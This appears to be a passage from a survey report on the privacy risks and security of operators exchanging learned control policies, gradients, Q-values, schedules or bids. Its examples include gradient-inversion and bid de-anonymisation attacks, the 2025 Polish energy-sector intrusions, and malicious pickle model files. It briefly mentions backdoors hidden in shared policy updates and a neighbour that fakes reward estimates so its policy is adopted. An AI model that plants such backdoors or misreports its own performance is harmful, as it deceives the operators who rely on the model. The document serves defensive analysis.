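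The test was narrow, however. To keep the experiment simple, He and Anle used what they call a "light-weight" scheme, in which a participant disguises the gradients through additive operations before uploading them. The attacker then searched for records that matched the disguised gradient, a search that any sound encryption would defeat. They did not test an attacker who had the key, and they do not say who would hold it. In schemes where all participants share one key, a curious coordinator needs the help of only one of them to decrypt the gradients.

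Someone also has to decrypt the combined gradient to use it. With three participants, B could subtract its own gradient and obtain the sum of the other two. If each of those came from a single record, B would be attacking a batch of two, well within the range the Hopper attack handled. The result supports encrypting gradients to protect them from a coordinator or eavesdropper who lacks the key, but it does not show that participants are safe from each other.

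He and Anle also rounded the gradients to a small number of levels. With 256 levels, the Hopper policy scored 70.3 and the state error was 0.038, about twenty times the error from noise that lowered the score by a similar amount. With 16 levels, the results were almost the same as with noise of variance 0.01. The advantage at 256 levels may not last, because an attacker who knew the fixed rounding rule could include it in the search. He and Anle do not report trying this.

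### Exchanging noisy Q-values

A Q-value is a single number, so it gives an attacker much less to work with than a gradient of 4,500 entries. Zhuo and colleagues designed their 2019 system, FedRL, for two participants that observe different parts of the same events, such as two hospitals treating the same patient. Suppose A observes rewards and B does not. Training then repeats four steps:

1. B computes Q-values from its own observations, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and sends them to A.
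2. A feeds B's values and its own noisy values into a small shared network, which produces a combined Q-value for each action.
3. A computes the training target, which is the reward plus the discounted best combined value, and sends it to B with its own noisy values.
4. Each participant adjusts its own Q-network and the shared network, whose parameters they pass back and forth.

A and B never exchange observations or the parameters of their own Q-networks, but Zhuo and colleagues state no privacy guarantee for the noise added to the shared Q-values. In one of the tests, the two participants move around a map and earn 50 points for meeting, so noise of about 1 point hides little. A's evening Q-values of −40 for discharging and −55 for waiting would still be easy to tell apart. If B could collect 100 noisy Q-values for the same state and action, averaging them would shrink the typical error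 to 0.1. Zhuo and colleagues also add no noise to the reward in the training target.

On the largest maps, A succeeded in 71.41% of attempts when it trained alone and 79.73% when the two participants pooled their raw data. Two versions of FedRL succeeded in 77.88% and 82.02% of attempts. The versions differ in whether the participants also add noise during testing, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. Neither version was trained without noise, so we cannot tell how much the noise reduced performance.

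FedRL came closer to pooling in success rate than in average reward, which was −52.7 with pooled data, −189.8 with the better version of FedRL and −285.9 for A alone. The federated participants met about as often as those trained on pooled data, but they apparently took longer routes or hit more obstacles. The equivalent for a battery might be a controller that avoids overloads but leads to much higher electricity costs.

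Another drawback of FedRL for infrastructure is that the participants need each other's Q-values for every decision, even after training ends. A would have to keep its connection to B open for the controller to work, so an intruder would have a permanent channel, and a failure at B could affect A's battery.

### Revealing only a sum

Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023), in *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by exchanging data only during training. Their participants work as a team with a single reward r. Each keeps its own Q-network, and the team's Q-value is the sum of the individual ones. For one record, the gradient for participant i is

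−2 (r + m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) × (gradient of Qᵢ)

where mᵢ = γ max Qᵢ(next state) − Qᵢ(current state, action taken)

The participant can compute the gradient of Qᵢ by itself. It needs the others only for the total of the m values.

Sending these values openly would reveal roughly how much reward the network attributes to each participant. In a well-trained team the bracket averages zero, so each m is roughly the negative of that reward. For a battery operator, m might be close to its cost at that step. Gohari, Hale and Topcu therefore use *secret sharing*, in which each participant splits its number into random pieces and gives one piece to each member of the group.

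Suppose operators A, B and C have the numbers 7, 12 and 5 and keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 107 becomes 7.

| Secret number | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 7 | 61 | 30 | 16 |
| B's 12 | 45 | 88 | 79 |
| C's 5 | 20 | 54 | 31 |
| Total of pieces received | 26 | 72 | 26 |

Each operator announces the total in its column. The three totals add up to 124, or 24 after dropping the first digit, which is the sum of the secret numbers. B has seen only one piece of A's number, and that piece could belong to any number from 0 to 99. B can still work out that A's and C's numbers add up to 12, so if C told B its number, B could work out A's. With only two operators, B could work out A's number from the sum alone, as with secure aggregation.

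Secret sharing does not protect against someone who later studies the trained network or watches its actions, so Gohari and colleagues also train with differential privacy. They limit the size of each gradient before adding noise so that they can state a privacy guarantee. The guarantee has an ε of 2.90 and allows a 0.00049 chance that this bound fails. It is about as weak as the total ε of 3 in the earlier 30-round example, and it protects only single episodes.

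They tested the method on a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, with three cooperating units against three opponents. Teams that used secret sharing won about as often as a team trained centrally on everyone's raw data. Adding differential privacy noise lowered the win rate to 80% of the original. In the Hopper gradient experiment, too, noise reduced performance while cryptography barely affected it.

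This method protects the policy as well as the records because nobody receives another participant's network. It would suit A and B less well than a team within one company, because there are only two of them and they have separate electricity bills instead of a shared reward. Three or more operators could use a second secret sum to combine their bills, but they would have to agree to train their policies to lower the group's total cost, even when this raised their own.

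### Answers to public test cases

Some operators want to learn from each other's policies without revealing how they built them. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *FedHPD*, do this through *distillation*, in which one policy learns from another's answers. The process has five steps:

1. The coordinator trains a rough controller in a simulator, collects states that this controller encounters, and sends a random selection of them to every participant.
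2. Each participant trains its own policy on private experience for several rounds.
3. Each participant runs its policy on the public states and sends the coordinator the probability of each action.
4. The coordinator averages the probabilities and returns the result.
5. Each participant adjusts its policy to bring its own probabilities closer to the average, then resumes private training.

The participants can use different networks and never reveal their parameters. Jiang and colleagues report significant improvements over training alone on standard tasks, and the public states did not need careful selection. The participants may still learn less than they would by pooling everything.

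The method adds no noise or encryption, so it has no mathematical privacy guarantee. It does not leak records directly, as gradients can, because each answer depends only on the policy and a public state. By the data processing inequality, a set of answers cannot reveal more than the policy that produced them.

The answers are still very close to what someone would need to copy the policy. Behzadan and Hsu made useful copies from a few thousand observed actions, whereas this coordinator receives the probability of every action in states it chose. If A's policy favours better actions in the standard way, the probabilities also reveal the gaps between Q-values. In the earlier example, A would have sent its entire policy in the first exchange if the public list had included all 240 possible states of its battery.

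Other participants see only the average, but this again hides nothing in a group of two.

A can control what it reveals by controlling the list. It could answer for ordinary evenings but not for transformer failures, which would keep the most valuable part of its policy secret. But rare failures are also what operators most want to learn about from each other. A should at least inspect the list, because a curious coordinator could choose states that reveal A's training settings or the limits of its equipment.

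### Sending parameters only to neighbours

Another approach limits who receives the policy instead of what they receive. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, simulated 25 radio transmitters that share 16 access points. Each transmitter has a policy and a dual variable, which sets the penalty for exceeding its transmission budget. It sends the true values of both only to its direct neighbours. Each transmitter also keeps estimates of the others' values and passes these estimates on.

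The estimates spread through repeated averaging. Suppose four operators start with an estimate of 0 for one of A's parameters, and A changes that parameter to 0.4. A and its direct neighbours add a total of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to their estimates, which raises the average over all four operators to 0.4. Each operator then repeatedly averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates until all four hold 0.4.

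This is useful for coordination but bad for secrecy. Dai and colleagues prove that every participant's estimates converge to the true parameters of every other participant, including those it never contacts directly, and in their simulation the errors approached zero. The method therefore delays the spread of A's policy without preventing it. Once the estimates have converged, an intruder can obtain all 25 policies by breaking into any one participant. At the 3% yearly risk per participant from the earlier illustration, the chance that at least one leaks them in a given year is 53%.

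The participants also share operating data. In the simulation, each one receives the states and actions of those up to two links away and the rewards of those up to three links away. The transmitters form a five-by-five grid in which diagonal neighbours are also linked, so the central one receives the states and actions of all the others.

Dai and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee and leave differential privacy to future work. Their method earned a higher return than two existing methods, and they attribute this to policies that take neighbours into account. Restricting direct transmission reduces what an eavesdropper on a single connection can collect at first. A version that spread estimates only as far as the controllers needed them would protect A for longer.

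### Is it safer to share policies or values?

Researchers disagree about whether sharing policies or sharing values better protects privacy. Gao and colleagues, who mainly study the cooperative backdoor, argue that participants should share policies and average them, because sharing values could leak private information. They add that nobody can directly invert a policy to reveal private data. Zhuo and colleagues instead send Q-values to protect data and models. Gohari and colleagues also base their method on values, but reveal only a sum.

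The two sides are protecting different secrets:

| What participants send | Secret it protects | Secret it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Value functions, and often the costs behind them | How the controller behaves |
| Noisy Q-values | Raw observations and network parameters | How the sender ranks actions, and by how much |
| A secret-shared sum of value differences | Each participant's records, costs and policy | The group's total at each step |

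If A mainly wants to hide its battery's wear cost, Gao and colleagues have a point, because several different costs can lead to the same policy. But sharing the policy gives away the controller that A spent two years developing. Sharing unprotected Q-values would expose both the cost and the controller.

Gao and colleagues did not test their privacy claim, and other results contradict its strong form. Pan, Wang and colleagues recovered most of a building's floor plan by querying a policy, and Magnac and Thesmar's result shows how a well-informed partner could calculate A's costs from a randomised policy. Averaging would hide an individual policy better, but only if someone could compute the average without first seeing the separate policies, and Gao and colleagues' system has no step that does this.

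They also argue that participants lose nothing by averaging policies instead of values, because the two are equivalent in training, but this is not true in general. Suppose a task gives 10 points for choosing left twice or right twice. A policy that always chooses left scores 10, and so does one that always chooses right. A policy that averages their probabilities chooses at random each time, so it makes the same choice twice only half the time and scores 5 on average.

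He and Anle's attack does not show that policies are safer to share either. It recovers records from the gradients of a value network, but a policy's gradients can leak records too. Li and colleagues attacked both kinds of gradient and identified every action in both cases, but which kind gave clearer images depended on the robots' cameras. When the robots had colour and depth cameras, the value gradients gave clearer colour images, with a typical error of about 9% of the brightness range compared with 14% for the policy gradients. When the robots had only a depth camera, the policy gradients gave much clearer images, with an error of about 1% compared with 5%.

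## Operators that exchange only plans, prices or schedules

Operators that only need to avoid a collision or an overload can train their own controllers and exchange a destination, a power limit or a price. Since neither side sends parameters, gradients or Q-values, a partner receives no policy to study and cannot hide a backdoor in an update. Simulations of satellites, data centres and local energy markets show how well operators can coordinate with such messages, but provide little evidence about what the messages reveal. The best evidence comes from real bids in the Texas electricity market.

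### Satellites that announce where they are going

The US Federal Communications Commission and Department of Commerce asked for comments on exchanging data to manage space traffic. Commercial satellite operators replied that they wanted to limit information that could show competitors their satellites' capabilities, health and lifespan (Dolan, Nayak and Balakrishnan, 2022, *Satellite Navigation and Coordination with Limited Information Sharing*). Without the operators' own precise position data, however, outside collision-warning services raise many false alarms, and operators trust their warnings less.

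Dolan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simulations to measure the value of satellites sharing their destinations. Three satellites and three pieces of debris started at random places in a square two kilometres wide. Each satellite had about an hour to reach its destination without hitting anything. Halfway through, one satellite's destination moved to a random point within a set distance of the old one. The researchers increased this distance from zero to one kilometre in steps of 20 metres. At each step they generated 100 starting arrangements and ran each one twice, with and without shared destinations. Nearby satellites exchanged their positions and velocities in both cases.

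A run succeeded if all three satellites reached their destinations. Sharing raised the success rate and shortened the average journey. The success rate rose only modestly when a satellite's destination moved less than 0.3 kilometres, since the other satellites could roughly guess the new destination from its current path. For larger changes the gain exceeded 100%, and above about 0.65 kilometres it began to shrink. Dolan and colleagues suggest that sharing plans helps less here because a satellite that could go almost anywhere is unlikely to choose the one course that leads to a collision.

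A gain of more than 100% means the success rate more than doubled, so it was below 50% without sharing. The study gives only the relative gain, which would be about 110% for a rise from 10% to 21% or from 45% to 95%.

With sharing, the satellites reached their destinations more often, but the median number of collisions did not change, so the experiment gives no evidence that they flew more safely. The median also may not reflect a change in the few worst runs, which matter most in orbit. The scoring may have contributed to the lack of change, because a satellite lost only 5 points for a collision, as many as it earned for reaching its destination, and the run continued afterwards.

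Dolan and colleagues call their simulated traffic unrealistically dense and say that only the general trends are meaningful. In emptier orbits, satellites would get in each other's way less often, so sharing destinations would presumably help less. The satellites also trained with a joint reward that summed all their results. Competing operators that trained separately might respond less helpfully to an announced destination.

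The study did not test what other operators could learn from an announced destination. They can track a manoeuvre from the ground once it begins, so an announcement mainly gives them earlier notice. A competitor might learn a few days in advance that a satellite is moving to serve a new region. A long record of announcements could reveal more. For example, if an operator that used to move its satellite out of the way started asking others to move theirs instead, a competitor might guess that the satellite was running out of fuel. Operators told the agencies they wanted to protect this kind of information.

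### Power paths for AI data centres

A destination is a plan that one operator announces to others. In a scheme from September 2026, the two sides instead exchange a set of options and a choice. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers*, consider a grid operator and a company whose data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. The company does not want to reveal its computing jobs, and the grid operator does not want to reveal its network. They coordinate in four steps:

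1. The grid operator calculates a set of power paths that it can safely supply. Each path lists the power for every data centre in every quarter-hour of the next day.
2. The company receives these paths and may choose any of them or any blend of them.
3. The company plans its computing to fit, then returns its chosen path and the periods in which it might pause to save a copy of a model in training. Engineers call this pause a *checkpoint*.
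4. The grid operator schedules its power stations so that supply holds up whenever the pauses occur within those periods.

Blending is safe because the grid model is linear. If a line can supply 8 megawatts to one site and 4 to another, and can also supply 4 and 8, then it can supply 6 to each.

The checkpoint windows matter because a pause stops many chips at once. The main test used a small standard network with one 300-megawatt training centre and two 50-megawatt centres for running finished models. In that test, a pause reduced demand by an average of 58.59 megawatts. Liu and colleagues compared four arrangements over 100 simulated days and measured how often the grid operator had to cut off customers.

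| What the grid operator planned with | Days without cuts | Average energy cut (megawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No information from the data centres, which ignored grid limits | 0 | 145.31 |
| Chosen power path | 92 | 0.36 |
| Path and one expected time for each pause | 11 | 8.82 |
| Path and a window for each pause | 100 | 0 |

Almost all the improvement came from agreeing on a power path. Giving the grid operator a single expected time for each pause was worse than ignoring the pauses, because the operator prepared for the wrong moment. A malicious partner could presumably do similar damage by announcing false windows. The last arrangement also planned for errors in the renewable forecast, which the two before it did not, so the windows may not be the only reason the remaining cuts disappeared. In exchange, the company gave up only 2.61% of its planned energy use.

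The results were different on a model of New York's grid, which has plenty of spare capacity. No arrangement led to cuts, but the arrangements differed in how much renewable energy they wasted. Without coordination, the grid wasted an average of 431 megawatt-hours. Sharing the path alone raised the average to 501, while sharing the path with checkpoint windows reduced it to 8. The most useful message therefore depends on the grid, and an operator could reveal its plan and gain nothing if it left out the information that mattered on that grid.

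Liu and colleagues call the scheme privacy-preserving because the exchange is compact and neither side sends its internal model, but they do not test what a recipient could infer. The exchange is also larger than their description suggests. The grid operator sent 165 paths, each containing 288 numbers to cover three data centres over 96 quarter-hours. The total of 47,520 numbers is about ten times the number of parameters in the dairy-farm policy.

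These numbers also reveal the grid's limits. To find each path, the grid operator pushes some combination of power demands as far as the network allows. Suppose operators A and B received such a set for their shared transformer. It would include a path in which A draws 12 units and B draws none, and another with the reverse. Either operator could see that the transformer's limit is 12 units. On a large network, many limits combine, so a recipient might not be able to tell which line caused which restriction, but it would still learn when the grid had the least spare capacity. That information would help someone planning an attack. The grid operator could send fewer paths, or paths that stop short of the limits, but this would leave the company less freedom.

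The company reveals less. If a pause lowers demand by 60 megawatts and the paused cluster keeps drawing a tenth of its normal power, then the cluster normally draws about 67 megawatts. The grid operator could divide that by the power of one chip to get a rough count of the chips. But its meters would show the same drop when the pause happened, so again the message mainly gives earlier notice. The company also makes only one choice a day. In a negotiation over prices, it would respond several times, and each response would help the grid operator estimate the company's cost curve.

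### System-wide indicators instead of messages

Operators could also react to public signals about the whole system instead of sending each other plans. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) simulates a local energy market with eight participants, including a hospital, a shopping mall and a solar farm, on a standard test network with 34 connection points. Each participant has a battery and can trade with the others or with the utility. Each participant's controller observes that participant's equipment, market prices and volumes, and ten indicators of how well the whole market is working.

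One of these indicators, the imbalance, is the difference between the energy participants want to buy and the energy they want to sell, divided by the grid's capacity. If buyers want 500 kilowatt-hours in an hour, sellers offer 410, and the grid can carry 1,800, the imbalance is 90/1,800 = 0.05. The coordination score is one minus the imbalance, or 0.95. Another indicator is the average congestion across the power lines, which doesn't show which lines are congested.

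The best controllers that trained separately reached 91.7% of the coordination score of a central controller with access to everyone's private data. They also kept the grid's energy balance steadier, with 31% less variance than in hybrid arrangements, where participants share private data during training but act alone afterwards. However, the separately trained controllers relied more on outside energy, whereas the central controller arranged more local trades. One of the three training methods that Salazar-Peña and colleagues tested failed when participants trained separately.

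The indicators may not explain all of this success. Salazar-Peña and colleagues also gave participants a bonus during training when the market did well overall, in proportion to how much each had helped. The experiment varied the training arrangement and the method, but kept the indicators and the bonus throughout. Companies in a real market would need to be paid such a bonus to have the same reason to cooperate.

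None of the study's performance measures covers leakage. An indicator that combines eight participants hides each one's data fairly well unless the other seven collude, but one that combined only A and B would hide little from either of them. Whoever calculates the indicators also needs each participant's trades and energy use. The market platform receives the participants' bids too, and has to decide what to publish.

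### What bids reveal after the names are removed

Power plant owners in a wholesale market submit bids that state how much electricity they would sell at each price. Market operators often publish these bids later so that researchers and regulators can look for abuse. To protect the sellers, market operators may wait several months, replace names with codes, or publish only totals.

From 2000 to 2017, Alberta's market operator published the prices companies had offered shortly after each hour, without naming the companies. Companies still responded to particular rivals, which suggests that they recognised each other's bids, and some used distinctive price patterns that appear to have helped them keep prices high. Analysts at the province's market monitor estimated that publication raised the average price by about 4%, or roughly $1.1 billion between 2010 and 2015, and the regulator ended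 the practice. The companies whose bids were revealed may have profited at their customers' expense, so an operator's willingness to share is poor evidence that sharing is harmless.

In November 2026, Ravi tested whether an outsider could identify power plants from coded bids (*Your bids are showing*, 2026). PJM, which runs the wholesale market in much of the eastern United States, replaces each generating unit's name with a code that changes every year. Texas's market operator, ERCOT, publishes the names after 60 days. Ravi took the Texas bids from January 2024 to September 2026, replaced the names with codes under PJM's published rules, and tried to recover the names. Ravi then checked the guesses against the real names.

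The attack uses three public US data sets. One lists each generator's capacity and minimum output, another gives each plant's monthly production, and the third records the hours in which large fossil-fuel units ran. For each coded unit, the attack lists every plant with a generator of roughly the right size, then makes six comparisons:

- whether the highest and lowest output match the plant's listed capacity and minimum
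- whether the amount offered rises and falls with the plant's monthly production
- whether days without a bid match days when the plant was idle
- whether peak output matches on days when the plant ran near full power
- whether the prices fit the amount of fuel the plant burns per unit of electricity
- whether a unit that appeared or disappeared during the year matches a plant that opened or closed

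A classifier trained on the 2024 data combines the six results into a probability for each plant. A second step searches for coded units with identical bid prices on the same days, because one owner often prepares the bids for all its units at a plant.

Ravi follows one gas unit of about 760 megawatts through the process. Of 70 candidate plants, eight matched its capacity and minimum output to within 1%, but the correct plant was not among them. The unit's monthly pattern had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct plant's production, compared with 0.25 for the plant that matched its size best. The unit made no offer on 150 days. Equipment at the correct plant was idle on 126 of those days (84%), compared with 39% of days overall. The classifier ranked the correct plant first.

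In 2025, the top guess was right for 25% of the 366 units that Ravi could check, and the correct plant was among the top five guesses for 45%. In 2026, these figures fell to 15% and 39%. Ravi attributes most of the drop in top-guess accuracy to incomplete public production data for 2026, so an attacker who waited for the full data would do better. The attack identified 75% of gas-fired steam units in 2025 but only 6% of wind farms and 11% of solar farms, many of which are similar in size and absent from the hourly records.

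These rates cover only units whose names clearly identify a plant. Ravi did not run the attack on PJM's data, which has no public names to check the results against. He expects similar results there for fossil-fuel plants, because PJM publishes the same kinds of information and its plants are about as distinctive. The test also left out storage. Public US records list the power limits and energy capacity of storage facilities, so A's battery could be easy to recognise if its size were unusual. A code would protect it better if hundreds of similar batteries took part in the market.

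### Why totals also leak

Publishing totals instead of coded records does not solve the problem. Ravi calculated exact daily totals for groups of Texas units that use similar technology. An attacker who knows the bids of every other unit in a group, even a group of 300, can still subtract them from the total to find the remaining unit's contribution.

An attacker can also use outages to learn about a unit's bids without knowing any others. The attacker compares the total during the outage with the totals just before and after it, and attributes the difference to the offline unit. Ravi used this method to estimate the share of each unit's capacity offered at very high prices. The estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the true shares, but most of this came from a few renewable and hydroelectric units with unusual bids. For fossil-fuel units, whose outages appear in public records, the correlation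 was only 0.32. Someone could try the same comparison on the indicators in a local energy market, for instance when the hospital's generator was known to be under repair.

Ravi instead proposes publishing monthly totals by plant type and price range, with enough random noise to give differential privacy. The guarantee covers everything a unit offers in a year, so it protects the unit's usual pricing as well as individual bids. The table shows how useful the totals remain and how much an attacker who knows all the other bids in the group can learn. The last two columns give the correlation between the attacker's estimates and the true shares of capacity offered at high prices.

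| What the market operator publishes | Error in the market's supply curve | Attacker's correlation, single units | Attacker's correlation, whole plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact totals | 7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisy monthly totals, ε = 10 | 11% | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Noisy monthly totals, ε = 4 | 25% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Noisy monthly totals that protect whole plants, ε = 10 | 20% | not measured | 0.30 |

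Even without noise, the totals have an error of 7% because Ravi counts at most 600 megawatts from any unit to limit the noise required. An ε of 10 is a weak guarantee on its own, since it allows one unit's bids to make an output up to about 22,000 times more likely. The measured correlations are more reassuring, but a better attack than those Ravi tried might do more damage.

This works much better than the noise that He and Anle added to robots' gradients, because readers of market data want totals over hundreds of units. At ε = 10, the typical noise in each published figure is 1,787 megawatts, about three times the most that one unit can contribute. That is tolerable when a group of gas plants offers 23,000 megawatts, but it would exceed the total of two units, so the method would be useless for A and B.

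Operators also can't use monthly figures to prevent an overload, because the figures come too late and don't show hourly peaks. During a cold spell in January 2026, the bids for the most expensive hour implied a price of about $192 per megawatt-hour, while the monthly totals implied $39. Ravi's method can help a regulator or researcher understand a market, but operators that share a transformer need to coordinate every hour.

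### What operators give up by not sharing policies

Operators that exchange only plans or prices do not benefit from one another's better policies. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2026) shows how large that benefit can be in mean-field games, which model populations so large that each participant responds to the overall distribution of the others instead of to particular individuals. Each participant trains its own Q-network, tests it to estimate its total reward, and sends the network's parameters and the estimate to its neighbours. It then keeps its own network or adopts a neighbour's, and is more likely to adopt networks with higher estimates.

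Benjamin and Abate prove that a population improves faster when all participants learn and copy the policies estimated to be best than when a single participant learns and everyone copies it. They assume that everyone ends each round of exchanges with the same policy and that the estimates rank the policies correctly. For example, if four participants have policies worth 10, 12, 14 and 20 points, copying one at random gives an average of 14, while copying the best gives 20.

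In the experiments, participants moved around a grid of 10,000 positions and earned rewards for gathering or for meeting at the same target. Those that shared policies did much better than those that learned alone, which hardly improved. In both tasks, they also beat the populations that copied one participant. In a more complex task, where participants had to stay together while avoiding a simulated shark, sharing and copying worked about equally well.

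Benjamin's doctoral thesis, *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control* (2025), extends the theory to populations that pursue a common goal. In it, populations that shared policies also coped better with unexpected shocks.

These gains may be much smaller for infrastructure. In the experiments, all participants have the same rewards and environment, so a policy that works for one works for the others, but a policy that scores well in A's suburb might overload equipment in B's factory district. The experiments also compare sharing a whole policy with sharing none, so they do not show whether participants could get most of the benefit by exchanging less, such as answers to test cases.

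The operator with the best policy also loses the most by sharing, because it gives that policy away and receives only worse ones. A company with a strong controller therefore has little reason to take part unless the others pay for its policy.

The method is also easy to abuse, because participants report their own estimates. Suppose a participant's own policy is worth 10 points, an honest neighbour's is worth 12, and a malicious neighbour claims its policy is worth 20. With one plausible setting of the adoption rule, the participant would choose the malicious policy more than 99.9% of the time. That policy would then completely replace the participant's own, whereas averaging would have diluted it. Benjamin leaves malfunctioning and adversarial communication to future work and presents no real-world case studies.

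### Comparing what operators gain and reveal

| What operators exchange | Coordination gained | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite destinations | Success rate more than doubled for some course changes, with no fewer collisions in the median run | Manoeuvres in advance, and perhaps fuel and health over time |
| Permitted power paths, a chosen path and checkpoint windows | No power cuts in 100 simulated days, compared with cuts every day | The grid's limits, and the size and timing of training runs |
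| System-wide indicators | 91.7% of a central controller's coordination score | Totals to participants, and individual bids and energy use to the platform |
| Coded bids, published later | Outside oversight of the market, but no hourly coordination | The plant behind 15% to 25% of the units checked, with a year of its prices |
| Policies and their estimated rewards | Much faster learning among identical participants | The whole policy, to every neighbour |

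The gains come from different simulations with different baselines, so they do not show which arrangement coordinates best. Only Ravi measured how much the messages leaked secrets, and the other entries in that column are inferred from what the messages contain. Ravi's result is a reason to distrust untested privacy claims, since removing names also seemed safe until someone compared the bids with public records.

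The data-centre scheme is the closest match for A and B. Each could receive a permitted range for the next day without sharing its policy. With a fixed limit of 6 units each, neither learns anything about the other, but on a day when A needs 4 units and B needs 8, A leaves 2 unused while B is 2 short. B can use those 2 units only if someone tells it they are free, and B would then know that A needs no more than 4.

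## Incident reports: how attackers entered operators' systems

Even if A and B exchange only tomorrow's power limits, they need a connection between their computers. The experiments and simulations leave that connection out, but investigators of real break-ins have to study such connections to find out how the attackers got in.

None of the incidents below involved a learned control policy that operators had shared. This is only weak evidence that sharing policies is safe, because most work on sharing them is still done in simulation and attackers have had few shared policies to target. The incidents are better evidence about the risks of the connections, passwords and files that any exchange needs.

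### Poland, 29 December 2025

During snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which the national incident-response team published in January 2026, compares the attacks to arson. The attackers destroyed data and equipment and asked for no ransom.

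Each farm had an internet-facing device that combined a firewall with remote access for staff. Logging in required only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given the attackers access to many farms. Behind the firewall, the attackers found control equipment that still had its factory passwords.

The attackers then damaged the devices that relay readings and commands between each farm and its distribution operator. The distribution operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, but losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time.

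This outcome favours controllers that can work alone, unlike FedRL's, which need a partner's Q-values for every decision. A battery that runs its own policy could keep operating, but if a coordinator normally sets its power limit, it would have to fall back on a fixed one.

At many of the farms, the attackers disabled the relay devices by replacing the built-in software with a corrupted version. Some devices could check a digital signature, which shows who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it, but nobody had switched the check on. Even with the check on, a flaw in it might have let the attackers bypass it. A's battery controller would need a similar check on new policies. A's own engineers should sign each policy after testing it, because an intruder in B's systems might be able to sign a file as B.

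At the large heat and power plant, signs of intrusion dated back to March 2025. Over several months, intruders stole passwords and explored the plant's computers, particularly the industrial control systems. On 29 December, attackers tried to wipe machines across the network, but security software stopped the wiping program on more than 100 of them. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people carried out both the earlier intrusion and the wiping attempt.

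AI had a minor role. A language model probably wrote the file-destroying function in one script that the attackers used against the manufacturer.

### From a wind farm to a second plant

A smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, also stopped working properly that morning. Contractors were doing maintenance there, and the plant's owner first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the others. Its investigation took more than three months, and in August 2026 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* set out the route the attackers had taken:

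1. They entered a wind farm through its internet-facing firewall.
2. Inside the farm, they logged in to a mobile router that linked the farm to its distribution operator.
3. The router gave them access to a private mobile network that the distribution operator managed for sites on its grid. A configuration error let any device on this network contact any other.
4. They searched the network and found an industrial controller at the heat and power plant, which still had its default password.
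5. Through that controller, they reached the plant's own control network. They explored it for about a week, then shut down the steam turbine and a water treatment system.

Customers kept their heat and electricity because the plant's staff quickly reset the damaged controllers and reloaded backup copies of the control programs while the attackers were still in the network. The resets shortened the outage but also erased logs that might have helped the investigators. An operator that runs learned policies would need a clean copy of them from before the last exchange, and a record of each update, stored where an intruder cannot reach it.

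The distribution operator had already restricted what the wind farm could send. It required all communication with the farm's control equipment to pass through a serial link, a simple connection between two devices, using a narrow protocol for readings and commands. The farm complied, but the requirement did not cover the router's administration page, which was accessible from the farm's internal network. The attackers took over the router that carried the approved link, so they did not have to send a false reading or command over it.

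CERT Polska thinks the restriction still makes a compromised farm less likely to serve as a way into the distribution operator's systems. The attackers' route, as CERT Polska reconstructed it, did not pass through the operator's control centre. But the restriction protected only the equipment at each end of the link, not other companies on the same network.

A and B would face the same risk if they exchanged one price an hour over such a network. If a distribution operator connects 200 sites and lets them contact each other as well as the operator, the network has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible connections between sites in addition to the 200 with the operator, and a default password at any one site could endanger the rest. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to reach a control network through a private mobile network. Its surveys found the same configuration error at many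 Polish companies, and it believes the error is widespread abroad.

The owner first blamed human error for the stopped turbine, even though a stoppage is easy to notice. If an attacker altered a battery's learned policy so that it charged during some evening peaks, the result might look like a bad forecast or a badly trained controller. Attacks through shared policies would therefore be hard to recognise, which may partly explain why none are known.

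### When the model is the way in

The attackers in the Polish incident needed passwords or flaws in network equipment. A malicious model file can give an attacker access without either, because the recipient opens it.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into two types. A data-based file holds values in a fixed layout, and the loading program copies them into place. A code-based file, such as a pickle file, holds instructions for rebuilding the model, and the loading program runs them. Code-based formats can therefore store more complicated models, but their instructions can be malicious.

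A and B don't need that flexibility, since they can agree to send only the 4,500 parameters. At four bytes each, these total 18,000 bytes, so the receiving program can reject any file of a different length. It can also reject any file with a value outside a reasonable range. These checks would leave no room in the file for a separate program, but they would not detect a backdoor hidden in the parameters.

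Public libraries still hold many pickle files. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. Kellas and colleagues reported 44.9% in 2025, but from a different sample, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how fast pickle use is falling.

A user can load pickle files with a restricted loader, which runs only approved instructions but also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues analysed 1,426 repositories with pickle models and found that 219 (15%) contained models rejected by the restricted loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A small control policy should rarely have this problem, because it needs no unusual instructions.

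Users can also scan files before loading them. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of the pickle models in Qin and colleagues' sample and labelled 21 unsafe. Judging by the researchers' figures, all 21 were harmless. In a wider test, the same tool raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the scanner's warnings. The researchers' own scanner detected all 92 malicious models in its test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but it is not known how well it would detect attacks designed to avoid it.

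### Malicious models in public libraries

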